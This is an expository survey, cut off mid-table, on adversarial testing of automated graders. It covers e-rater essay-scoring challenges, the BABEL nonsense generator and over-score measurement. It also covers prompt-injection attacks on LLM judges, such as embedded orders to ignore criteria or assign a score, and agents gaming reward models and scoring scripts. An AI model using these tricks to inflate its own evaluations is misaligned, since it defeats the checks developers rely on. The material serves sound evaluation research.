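# Adversarial testing of automated graders and judges

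## What an attack on a grader is and how it is measured

A grader is any person, model or program that turns an answer into a score. Automated graders mark student essays, rank AI systems on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a common scoring rule) and supply the reward used to train language models. All of these uses depend on better answers getting higher scores. Adversarial testing of a grader is the deliberate search for poor answers that get high scores.

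Concern about attacks on graders predates language models. In the 1990s, critics of essay-scoring software objected that it might work only on essays written in good faith, and that playful or hostile students would fool it. The scores now matter more, and programs do much of the searching for ways to fool graders.

### The kinds of grader

Human raters are the oldest kind of grader, and many automated graders are meant to reproduce their marks cheaply. A trained rater reads an essay and judges its reasoning and evidence against a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions.

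A feature-based essay scorer calculates a score from measurable features of an essay, without reading it. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used one such scorer, e-rater, since 1999. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) use two terms from earlier work to explain the approach. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality of writing, such as fluency, and a "prox" is something measurable that tends to accompany it. The software measures proxes and combines them into a score. In the version they describe, several features are rates of error in grammar, usage and mechanics. Another compares the essay with a template that has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point adds nothing to that feature. According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, the engine is used in low-stakes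 practice tests and, in high-stakes tests, alongside human ratings. The updated TOEFL relies more on software. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements*, an AI scoring engine scores the speaking and writing answers, though human rating remains part of the process.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of answers, C is the context (instructions, criteria and possibly worked examples) and R is the verdict. The judge gives an absolute score if X contains one answer, a preference if it contains two, and a ranking if it contains more. Developers use such judges to compare models, filter data, and check what AI agents do or how they reason.

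A reward model is also a neural network, but it outputs a single number. Developers typically train it on records of which answers people preferred, then use the number as the training signal for another model. Its flaws therefore shape the behaviour of any model trained with it, as well as distorting rankings.

A scoring script is code that grades by running tests or comparing outputs. Coding benchmarks depend on such scripts, and companies choose models partly by the results. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that to grade most coding tasks, the evaluator has to run code that the agent under test wrote, and that this code can tamper with the evaluation while it runs.

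These graders fail in different ways. A reward model may overvalue a style of writing, while a scoring script may accept a forged report of success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining failures with such different mechanisms into one rate, a warning that applies to most headline comparisons between graders.

A grader can give scores that are too high even when nobody is attacking it. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports a study of the GRE's analytical writing task in which e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than trained human raters did. E-rater was trained on essays written by people, in which clean grammar and good organisation usually accompany good reasoning. AI-generated essays can have the grammar and organisation without the reasoning, and the weights learned from human essays then inflate their scores. An attacker deliberately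 looks for cases like this, where work has the features a grader rewards but lacks the quality those features usually indicate.

### Over-score and the worst case

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement, defines red-teaming as probing AI systems for failures. In its account, the tester varies the input to find one that makes the model behave badly. A tester attacking a grader can instead keep the question fixed and vary the answer, looking for a bad answer that scores well. The chapter also uses a working judge as a stand-in for an ideal criterion of success. In a test of a grader, that judge is the target, so the tester needs another way to tell good answers from bad.

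Some notation makes this exact. Let x be a task, y an answer to it, and A the set of answers that the rules allow. The grader gives the score g(x, y). The reference quality q(x, y) is how good the answer is by a standard independent of the grader, on the same scale. The over-score is the difference g(x, y) − q(x, y), and the worst case is its largest value:

W(x) = max over all y in A of [g(x, y) − q(x, y)]

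A tester tries only some of the answers in A. The best found value, B(x), is the largest over-score among the answers tried. Since those answers all belong to A, B can never exceed W, provided the tester has measured q correctly.

The proviso matters because a careless reference check can push the measured B above the true W. Suppose a grader gives 9 to an answer that deserves 8, but a hasty reference check rates it 3. The over-score then appears to be 6 when it is really 1. A search that keeps the answers with the largest apparent over-scores will tend to collect such mistakes.

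*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines nearly the same quantities for whole policies, a policy being a model's distribution over answers, and averages the gap over tasks. Wahi separates the largest gap that exists in a class of policies from the gap that a particular search reaches, and cautions that the gap is meaningful only when both scores share a scale and can't be used to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration. Wahi also proves that enlarging the class can only raise the largest gap or leave it unchanged. The same holds for enlarging A. A benchmark where the agent hands over an entire modified computing environment allows more than a contest that accepts a single program, so W can be larger for the benchmark.

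Developers usually check a grader by comparing its scores with human ratings on a sample of ordinary answers and reporting the agreement, which doesn't measure W. Attali and Burstein recall a common finding that a scorer using only essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another. Length is a decent proxy for quality in honest essays. But W is a maximum over everything the rules allow, including long essays that nobody would write in good faith, so it can be very large even when the average over honest work looks fine.

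An exploit is a repeatable way of producing answers with a large over-score. Requiring repeatability excludes lucky accidents, but it doesn't explain why a given answer scored too high. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes an agent whose visible score is the share of orders marked complete, within a scope that the agent itself submits. True progress is the share of required orders with a correct entry. Three scripted episodes end with the same score and the same true progress, and so the same gap, yet one is an honest failure and another left required orders out of the scope. To tell them apart, the experimenters repair the suspected mechanism in the final state and score it again. The episode counts as an exploit only if the original score was higher than the new one. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, instead counts an exploit attempt when the agent's commands themselves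 show the purpose, even if something blocked the attempt. That is the right count for judging an agent's conduct, but a grader should be judged by the over-score, regardless of what the agent intended.

Exploits also differ in how much effort they take to find. The steepest exploit gains the most over-score per unit of search or training effort. The worst-case exploit has the largest over-score, W, regardless of how hard it is to find. The two can differ greatly. In an invented example, an LLM judge scores answers about why a certain bridge collapsed from 1 to 10, and an attacker starts with a thin answer that correctly scores 3.

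| Answer | Grader's score | Reference quality | Over-score | Queries needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin answer, as first written | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
| The same answer, padded to three times the length | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong answer supported by invented test results | 9 | 2 | 7 | 400 |
| Wrong answer in an odd format that nobody thinks to try | 9 | 1 | 8 | over 100,000 |
| Excellent answer | 10 | 10 | 0 | not an exploit |

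Padding is the steepest exploit, at 0.6 points of over-score per query. The invented test results gain less than 0.02 points per query, but their over-score is more than twice as large. W is 8, the over-score of an answer that no realistic search would find. A tester with a budget of 50 queries reports a best found value of 3, and one with 1,000 queries reports 7 for the same judge. Hardening means changing a grader so that known exploits stop working. If the developers harden this judge by retraining it to ignore padding, the first tester's exploit no longer works, but W is still 8.

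A training process that pursues only the grader's score would do best with the excellent answer in the last row of the table, which has no over-score. Wahi makes the general point that maximising the score does not usually maximise the over-score. A model trained against a flawed grader may therefore come close to a terrible exploit without settling on it. This is lucky for the developer, but it is poor evidence about W.

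The best value found by a search is hard to interpret without the search budget. According to the Stanford chapter, an attack that works 1% of the time on a single try works at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Two testers can therefore report 1% and 98% for the same weakness if one measures success per try and the other measures success within 392 tries.

### How a tester knows that an answer is bad

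Everything above assumes a value for q, and the tester cannot take it from the grader under test.

The easiest solution is to use an answer that ignores the question, because nobody then has to judge whether it is bad. The tester replaces every student's answer with the same fixed text, and any passing mark is an over-score. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested an LLM grader this way with filler, pleas for a good mark and imitations of the scoring format, and the grader rejected over 90% of them. Other LLM judges have done worse against constant answers. Whatever the result, the method covers only a small part of A, and a grader that rejects irrelevant text may still give too high a mark to a relevant answer that is wrong.

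For on-topic answers, testers often use a more expensive judge as the reference, such as a panel of experts or a stronger model with more time. Essay researchers have an idealised version of this, the true score, which is the average mark an essay would get from many human raters. Averaging removes the noise of individual raters but leaves any bias they share, and Attali and Burstein repeat a warning that human raters are highly fallible, especially on essays. Models are imperfect references too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) took 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all of which had scored above 0.85 with a reward model. The reward model averaged 0.91 on the genuine answers and 0.89 on the exploits, as expected given that filter. GPT-4, working from the text alone, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, so it detected much of what the reward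 model missed, but not all of it.

When exploits are rare, even modest errors by the reference judge can make the measured exploit rate much too high. If 2% of answers are exploits, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, it will flag 11.6% of all answers (0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 98%), and most of those flags will be false alarms.

Testers can avoid some of this by choosing questions whose answers they know and withholding those answers from the grader. Forecasts about a current political crisis are hard to grade, so a tester can use a past crisis instead. The grader marks forecasts of that crisis using only documents from before it began, and the tester, who knows how it ended, can see which confident forecasts were wrong. Testers can do the same in specialist fields by having non-specialists grade and specialists provide the reference answers.

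The tester can instead choose a task where failure is visible. To test whether a model could slip a security hole past a code reviewer, the tester can ask an attacking model for code that passes review and deletes a particular file when it runs, then check whether the file is gone. This test is informative only to the extent that getting the deletion past the reviewer is about as hard as getting a security hole past it. Impossible tasks also make failure visible. Houlamy and colleagues describe a benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose unit tests contradict the written specification, so any pass shows cheating. Testers can also find errors without knowing the correct answer. If two answers contradict each other and both get top marks, at least one of them has been scored far too high, even if nobody can tell which.

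### Access and search

How well an attacker's search works depends partly on what the attacker can see. With scores only, the attacker submits an answer, reads the mark and tries a variation, but on a ten-point scale most small changes don't move the mark. Probabilities give finer feedback. An LLM judge computes a probability for each verdict it might give, so an edit that raises the chance of an 8 from 5% to 20% counts as progress even if the mark remains a 6. With the full weights, the numbers that define the network, the attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would move the score, and test only the promising changes. A scoring script has no weights, and the nearest equivalent is its source code. Houlamy and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who can read all the grading code but not the expected answers. An adaptive attack is one designed or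 tuned against a particular grader and its defences. An attacker without access to the target can instead develop an exploit on a similar grader and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

The simplest search is best-of-n, in which a model draws n answers to the same question and the procedure keeps the one with the highest grader score. The model doesn't change, but *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) observes that taking the top of many candidates favours the rare cases where the evaluator overstates quality. Wahi works through an exact example with five possible outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. A good output (quality 0.9, score 0.8) comes up 16% of the time, a mediocre one with an inflated score (quality 0.4, score 0.92) 3.5% of the time, and a nearly worthless one with a perfect score 0.5% of the time. Expected quality rises from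 0.31 with a single draw to a peak of 0.68, by calculation at eight draws. It falls to 0.29 with 100 draws, and with 1,000 the nearly worthless output is selected almost every time and quality is close to 0.10. The grader overscores the more common exploit by 0.52 and the rarer one by 0.90, so here too the search tends to find the smaller exploit first.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model repeatedly writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n can return only answers that the model already produces occasionally. Training can turn an extremely unlikely behaviour into a habit that carries over to new questions, provided the model happens to produce that behaviour or a series of steps towards it that each score slightly higher. Steep exploits have an advantage because they raise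 the score early. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits the search but doesn't remove exploits close to that model. Ordinary training rewards the grader's score, g, so any over-score it finds is a by-product. A tester with a usable reference can instead reward the over-score itself, g − q, to train a model to attack the grader deliberately.

If q is measured correctly, each of these searches gives a lower bound on W, because an exploit worth 3 points proves that the worst case is at least 3. The searches don't give an upper bound. In the bridge example, the tester who stopped at padding recorded less than half of the true W, and would have recorded the same number if the grader had no worse exploit. It is an open question whether W can be estimated from the size of the exploits people find or the effort it took to find them.

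## Studies in which people try to fool a grader

One way to look for exploits is to tell people how a grader works and ask them to beat it. ETS did this with its essay scorer, e-rater, seven years before the software began marking GRE essays. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writers for essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Critics had complained that a computer can't tell an inspired essay from one that is correct but ordinary, and the researchers thought sceptics should have the chance to find the faults themselves.

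### The 2001 challenge to e-rater

Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research, describe a study in which 27 people tried to fool e-rater, an automated essay grader. The participants included undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. Each got a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for, along with two essay questions from a set of four. Two of the four questions asked for an opinion on an issue, and the other two asked for a critique of a short argument. For each question, participants were asked to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why. ETS received 63 of the 108 essays that full participation would have produced.

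Two trained readers marked each essay by the exam's own criteria, from 1 to 6, with a 0 for essays that ignored the question. They knew the general aim of the study but not whether a particular essay was meant to get too high or too low a mark from e-rater. The researchers then compared e-rater's mark with the average of the readers' marks.

The writers made predictions for 54 of the essays.

| Result | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
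|---|---|---|
| Submitted with a prediction | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong in the predicted direction | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| – by half a point | 6 | 4 |
| – by 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| – by 2 points or more, but under 3 | 5 | 3 |
| – by 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |

A half-point gap between e-rater's mark and the two readers' average is weak evidence that e-rater was fooled. The readers differed by exactly one point on about 40% of the essays, which puts their average halfway between two marks, so e-rater's whole-number mark had to miss it by at least half a point. If only errors of a full point or more are counted, writers still succeeded more often at getting undeserved high scores (20 of 30) than undeserved low ones (6 of 24).

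The imbalance makes sense for a scorer that measures proxies, because a writer can get an undeserved low mark only by producing a good essay without those proxies, which is hard. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, the 2013 position statement of the National Council of Teachers of English, the essays that e-rater marked too low had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Part of the imbalance may have nothing to do with tricks, though. Another ETS study in the same collection found that e-rater tended to bunch marks in the middle of the scale, and a scorer that does this will overrate weak essays whether or not anyone is trying to fool it. The study in which writers tried to fool e-rater had no comparison group of weak essays written in good faith. Bunching might explain some of the one-point errors, but hardly the three-point ones.

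The largest over-scores came from repetition. Some writers pasted in the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded its first sentence, swapped a few key words and shuffled the remaining sentences. Essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic also scored well if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE mentions essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers because they borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with the argument they were supposed to criticise.

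The two human readers still agreed closely on these essays, but e-rater agreed with them much less. The readers' scores were within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, and e-rater's were within a point of theirs on about 65%. The correlation between the readers was 0.82, against 0.42 and 0.37 between e-rater and each of them. On ordinary GRE essays, Wendler and Bridgeman report correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 between a later version of e-rater and a human rater, about as high as between two humans. The versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a grader's agreement with humans on honest essays is a poor predictor of its agreement with them on essays written to fool it.

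The automated grader may have over-scored essays by more than the recorded amounts. NCTE objects that test makers train human raters to score as a computer would, for example by telling them not to judge whether the information in an essay is accurate. If the two readers ignored accuracy, their marks for essays full of false claims were too high.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. According to a later summary in *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), ETS's newer versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay directly to human raters, without an e-rater score.

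### Five per cent of the words, or all of them

In 2014, two groups attacked e-rater by way of its liking for long, rare words and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) summarises a study by Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni that used real GRE essays. A program replaced up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. This was meant to imitate a candidate who memorises a list of impressive substitutes and uses them in the exam. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction scored higher.

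Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL, which takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. On the project's web page, *BABEL Generator*, Perelman explains that defenders of automated scoring kept replying that expert writers could fool the software but students couldn't, so the team used a program less intelligent than any student. According to Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, the team worked largely from the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater and needed four weekly meetings. The essays got high scores from all four scoring engines that the team could reach, including e-rater, which they accessed by paying to use ETS's practice site for the GRE.

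The team obtained 38 scores from that site. Sixteen essays got a 6, the top mark, eighteen got a 5 and four got a 4. Longer essays tended to score higher. The generator normally wrote about 500 words, so Perelman made longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs. Of the 21 essays with 950 words or more, 14 got a 6, compared with 2 of the 17 shorter ones. The four essays that got a 4 were the four shortest. Another essay, of 1,071 words, got no score because the site rejected it as too long, which seems to be the only problem e-rater flagged in any of the essays.

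Both results can be true of the same scorer because the studies used different sets of allowed answers, A. In the substitution study, A contained real essays with at most one word in twenty changed, which is ten words in a 200-word essay. BABEL's A contained any text of up to 1,000 words. The substitution study was therefore unlikely to find anything as bad as BABEL did.

The starting essays also left different amounts of room for over-scoring. A real essay that deserves a 4 and gets a 4 can be over-scored by at most 2 points, however clever the substitutions. A BABEL essay deserves the bottom mark, so it can be over-scored by the full range of the scale. The two studies also summarised their results differently. Bejar and colleagues applied one trick to many honestly written essays and reported how often the score moved, rather than searching for the essay that gained most. If e-rater's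 marks were rounded to whole points, the rounding would also have hidden many small gains.

BABEL more or less establishes the size of the worst case for an attacker who may submit anything. A 6 for an essay worth 1 is an over-score of 5 points, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 6. Searches rarely reach W itself, and this one did only because the scale is short.

An examiner most wants to know the largest over-score among essays that a student could write from memory in half an hour. The 5% limit is probably too strict for that, since a determined student could memorise more than ten words, and BABEL has far more freedom than a student would. The writers of 2001 came closer, because any student can repeat a paragraph, and essays like that gained three points or more from the e-rater of the time. An experiment between the two extremes, which neither group ran, would raise the share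 of replaced words from 5% upwards and record both the e-rater score and the human score at each step.

### A perfect detector and an objection to it

In ETS's reply to BABEL, Cahill and colleagues first used it to generate more than 100,000 essays on 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version with new features for grammar and coherence gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks, where many essays dropped to a 3, but scores on the other two barely changed.

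They then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays from the features e-rater already computes. For comparison, they used honest student essays on the same questions, chosen so that e-rater gave them a similar spread of scores. On 41,260 essays held back from training, the classifier made no mistakes.

The classifier achieved a perfect result because BABEL's essays were easy to tell from honest ones. Their vocabulary was so strange that their values on e-rater's measure of word rarity didn't overlap with those of the honest essays on any of the five tasks. Rarer vocabulary raises an essay's e-rater score however implausible the value is, so the same words that raised the BABEL essays' scores also made them easy to detect.

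Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how often it raised false alarms. The abstract gives the number of flagged essays as 76, but the breakdown by task (1, 1, 0, 12 and 76) adds up to 90, so the published total appears to cover only one task. Even using the higher count, the detector flagged only about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had already given 89 of the 90 essays a score of 1 or declared them unscorable, and the remaining essay had a 2. In a high-stakes exam, a flagged essay goes to another human rater, so a false alarm only delays the student's score.

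Perelman argues that the detector solves "a problem that does not exist", because no student can run BABEL in an exam hall. Students can still learn BABEL's techniques, especially padding and the use of memorised rare words, and he expects the detector to miss essays written this way. He adds that ETS has not fixed the real defect, since e-rater still gives the nonsense a moderate to high score and the detector runs only afterwards.

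The claim about the defect holds up. But the detector recognises the output of one program as it stood at the time, and its perfect accuracy comes from a test on more output of the same kind. Nobody tuned BABEL to get past it, for example by choosing less exotic words, so the experiment contains no adaptive attack. The run on real exam essays measures false alarms, not the ability to catch cheats. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge most of this, saying that their work deals with one gaming strategy and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general remedy aimed at the actual flaw, a measure of how closely related the words in an essay are in meaning. It was less reliable than the detector. It separated BABEL essays from honest ones almost completely on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped a good deal on the fifth, where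 students summarise and compare two sources.

Perelman's argument about students is weaker than it looks. If no student can write a BABEL essay, then BABEL's high scores don't show that a student could earn them. He would need to show that coaching can teach students enough of BABEL's habits to gain marks, and he offers no experiment with coached students. The closest evidence he cites is a study by ETS's own researchers (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012), in which e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. The researchers suggested that one reason might be coaching schools that teach students to memorise long passages. If so, real candidates are using an exploit, though a much smaller one than BABEL's. But other differences between candidates from mainland China and those from elsewhere could also explain the gap.

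The rules of the exam also limit what a student could gain. According to the rules Perelman quotes, ETS averages the human and e-rater scores only if they closely agree. Otherwise a second human reads the essay and e-rater's score is dropped. An essay that e-rater rates 6 and a human rates 1 therefore gains nothing. To benefit, a student would need an essay that e-rater overrates by about a point, without causing a disagreement large enough to bring in a second reader, and the final mark would rise by half of that. BABEL measured the worst case for e-rater alone, which differs from the worst case for the exam. The two are the same for an exam or practice site that relies only on the software.

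One of the real essays that the detector flagged casts some doubt on the claim that the problem doesn't exist. The essay summarises a passage about an invasive flatworm, but it uses "perusing" to mean "reading" and says that the worm has no "characteristic" predators, rather than no natural ones. It reads as though somebody had replaced the ordinary words in a sensible text with fancier near-synonyms, which is roughly the strategy that Bejar and colleagues simulated. It might also be the work of a struggling second-language writer. If the substitutions were a deliberate trick, then a person produced text similar to BABEL's under exam conditions, and the detector caught it.

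An experiment could decide the matter by coaching a random half of a group of students in padding and rare words for a few weeks, then having all of them write under exam conditions. Human raters who don't know which students were coached would score the essays as a reference. If coaching raises e-rater's scores more than the human scores, Perelman is right about the danger. Running the detector on the same essays would show whether it helps.

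### A contest to make LLM judges disagree

LLM judges do read the essay, in some sense, so a writer can include instructions that the judge may follow. This attack was not possible against e-rater.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) describes "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", a contest on the machine learning competition site Kaggle. Entrants submitted short essays, several LLM judges scored each one, and the entrants' results depended on how strongly the judges disagreed. The organisers wanted to know whether somebody could get an individual judge to give an inflated score far from the group's consensus.

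This rule gets around the need for a reference quality. If one judge gives an essay 9 and another gives it 1, then whatever the essay is worth, at least one of them is wrong by 4 points or more. In general, for two scores g₁ and g₂ and any reference quality q,

|g₁ − q| + |g₂ − q| ≥ |g₁ − g₂|

so the larger of the two errors is at least half the disagreement. No human reader has to look at the essays. The price is that the rule doesn't say which judge is wrong, or in which direction. An entrant can do well by talking one judge down to an undeserved low mark, which isn't an over-score at all.

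A more serious drawback is that the rule gives no credit for a worthless essay that gets top marks from every judge, because the judges don't disagree. Such essays may well exist, since Maloyan and Namiot found in their own experiments that attacks that worked on one model also worked on another in 50.5% to 62.6% of attempts. The contest therefore steered entrants away from shared exploits, which are the dangerous ones for anyone who relies on a panel of judges.

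The winning entry scored 30.010 on the contest's scale. It began with a long run of obscure words, apparently meant to confuse the judge, then told the judge to disregard the essay and give a particular score. It seems to have named two different scores in two different ways, so that judges following different parts of the text would give very different scores. Other leading entries were similar. Nearly all of the effective ones contained a direct order about the score. Many used unusual formatting to make the order look separate from the essay, and some presented it as coming from an authority. The winning score can't be converted into points of over-score, so it doesn't show how bad the worst answer is for any single judge.

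Maloyan and Namiot also tested whether obscure words help when the aim is only to change one judge's verdict. On the larger of two Gemma models from Google, a plain order succeeded 57.5% of the time, and the same kind of order placed after many rare words succeeded 48.7% of the time. On the smaller model, the rates were 66.7% and 55.5%. So the obscure words, the most eye-catching part of the winning attack, seem useless or even harmful for this purpose, though they may have helped to split a panel. The paper gives 200 trials for each rate, so every rate should be a multiple of half a percentage point. Since 48.7% isn't, the rates can't all come from simple counts of successes, and I wouldn't rely much on a difference of nine points.

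A grader can be fooled without direct orders. No More Marking, which collects human judgements on pairs of student scripts, added two invented expert opinions to an LLM judge's prompt, both claiming that the weaker script was better. The judge changed 75% of its decisions, and its agreement with human judges fell to 15%. A student would normally have no access to that part of the prompt, but the test shows how readily this judge changed its decisions in response to unsupported claims.

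### What human challengers find and what they miss

People are good at finding exploits that a tester working through a fixed list of tricks would miss. Powers and colleagues gave their writers no such list, and the writers found that they could fool the scorer by repeating paragraphs. It is a little surprising that the scorer's developers left such a crude weakness open. In the Kaggle contest, entrants worked out that a single text could raise some judges' scores and lower others'.

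Coverage of possible tricks is much poorer. If one writer in ten would think of a particular trick, a group of 27 writers thinking independently will miss it about 6% of the time. If only one in fifty would think of it, the group will miss it 58% of the time. A small group will therefore tend to report the obvious exploits. The 2001 procedure also had no second round in which writers could see their scores and build on what had worked.

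The owner of a grader can further narrow the search for ways to fool it by deciding who may test it. Perelman reports that Pearson refused him access to its essay scorer because he wanted to show why it doesn't work, and that ETS would let him use e-rater for research only if ETS could review what he published. Any study the owner runs is therefore likely to leave out some of the people most motivated to fool the grader.

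Such a study is also hard to repeat. ETS could run the 63 old essays through a new version of e-rater, but the result would mostly show whether the repetition flag works. To find out what the new version misses, ETS would have to invite people again, and they would bring different ideas. If fewer of them succeeded, e-rater might have improved, or the participants might have been less inventive.

BABEL avoided this problem because it was a human idea turned into a program. Cahill and colleagues could use it to generate thousands of essays and run the same ones through two versions of e-rater. They found that the newer version was only slightly harder to fool.

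## Experiments with a fixed list of tricks

To run the same attack on every version of a grader, a developer needs tricks that a program can apply. The program takes a set of ordinary answers, alters each one in a prescribed way, such as pasting the text in twice, and sends both versions to the grader. For N answers y₁ to y_N and a trick s, the result is the average change in score, or lift:

lift(s) = (1/N) Σ [g(x, s(yᵢ)) − g(x, yᵢ)]

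A suitable trick adds nothing of value to an answer, so the reference quality stays the same or falls, and any rise in the score is a rise in over-score. The tester doesn't need to know how good the original answers were, which avoids much of the difficulty of measuring q. But this lift in the score leaves out any over-score the answer already had, which can be the larger part.

### Padding short answers

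In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) applied this design to three programs that mark short answers and found that some were much easier to game than others. *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent that also lists Heilman as an inventor, gives results for three scorers on ten questions. The tricks were to repeat the answer once or twice more, to add 15 or 30 words from the question, and to add between 5 and 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Counting combinations, there were 53 ways to alter an answer.

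On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised one scorer's average mark by more than a point. Repetition alone gained much less. Two extra copies added 0.18 points on average with that scorer, and less with the other two. All three scorers gave some credit for words copied from the question.

The number of combinations grows quickly as the list gets longer, and the patent suggests skipping some of them. If four copies of an answer score lower than three, for example, the program needn't try five, six or seven. This saves time, but it assumes that once a score starts to fall, it won't rise again.

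### Fifteen attacks on LLM judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a program that tests LLM judges with 15 attacks and 7 defences. Its 188 test items cover translation, summarising, three kinds of coding task, mathematics, logic and professional knowledge. Eight of the attacks are simple, hand-written tricks, such as asking for a high score, telling the judge to ignore its criteria, claiming that the grading is already finished, adding invented praise, or combining several of these. The other seven are search methods, most of which adjust the text to a particular judge, so the attack text can vary even though the list of methods is fixed.

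The combination of tricks was among the strongest attacks. In a comparison of five judges on translation, it raised every judge's average score by 5 to 6 points out of 10.

The success rates in the paper are harder to interpret. For each answer, the researchers rescale the change in the judge's score to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the change in quality measured by an automatic metric. The attack counts as a success if the result is above zero. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, telling it to ignore the criteria counted as a success on 57% of translations, even though the average score fell slightly. The quality correction also looks wrong in an early version of the paper. It is nearly the same for most attacks on a given judge but differs between judges, although the quality of a text shouldn't depend on which judge scores it.

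A later version tests ten judges against seven attacks, and ranking the judges by attack success rate gives a different order than ranking them by average gain. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time but gained an average of only 1.2 points out of 10 after the correction. Attacks on JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller model trained for grading, succeeded least often (62%) but gained more on average (1.7 points). No family of judges was consistently robust, and neither training for grading nor stronger reasoning reliably helped. The most extreme result was on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, where an order to ignore the context gained 8.6 points, close to the maximum.

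An average over a list of tricks can hide a judge's weakness to one of them. A judge that gives 9 extra points for one trick and none for the other six has the same average gain, 1.3 points, as a judge that gives 1.3 extra points for each of the seven.

The judge's instructions also made a large difference. In these tests the judge compared two translations, and the researchers counted how often it failed to choose the reference translation, so the failure rates include any ordinary mistakes. When given a false claim that the grading was finished, Mistral-7B failed 96% of the time under the widely used Arena-Hard instructions and 49% under Google's Vertex instructions. Llama-3.1-8B never failed under the Arena-Hard instructions but failed 73% of the time under Vertex.

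Li and colleagues then looked for better instructions. Starting from Arena-Hard, they replaced one component at a time, such as the requirement to explain the verdict, and kept the versions that did best against a single trick. The new instructions cut Mistral-7B's average failure rate over three tricks from 62% to 17.5%. But on Openchat-3.5, the judge used for the tuning, they had an average failure rate of 6.1%, against 2.1% for Arena-Hard, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that the new instructions consistently outperform the existing ones.

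The defences also had drawbacks. The one with the lowest attack success rate, 17%, breaks words into unusual fragments before they reach the judge. By the researchers' measure, it preserved less than 30% of the judge's usefulness on honest answers.

Li and colleagues also tested two commercial grading services from Alibaba Cloud, PAI Judge and PAI Judge Plus, which score answers from 0 to 10. Five hand-written tricks and a standard search method barely changed the score of the one flawed answer the researchers examined. A new search, guided by the services' own scores, didn't reliably raise it either. The researchers then added repetitive, irrelevant text to the end of the answer this search had produced. With 2,000 characters of input, both services gave it an overall score of about 8.

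The effect of length was erratic. PAI Judge Plus gave the answer about 1 at 1,005 characters and again at 1,585, so a program that stopped adding text when the score fell, as the ETS patent suggests, could have missed the score of 8. This one answer shows that a grader can resist each trick alone and still be vulnerable to a combination, but not how common that weakness is.

### Persuasive remarks in wrong mathematics

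A command to the judge is easier to filter out than a misleading remark about the answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters can recognise a command by its wording, while misleading content has to be caught by checking whether several judges agree.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested remarks of this second sort on mathematics, where a remark cannot change whether a solution is correct. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people then checked. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive remark. The table covers the four judges whose detailed results appear in the paper's main text, which gives 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each kind of remark.

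| Kind of remark | Cases where the score rose (of 24) | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
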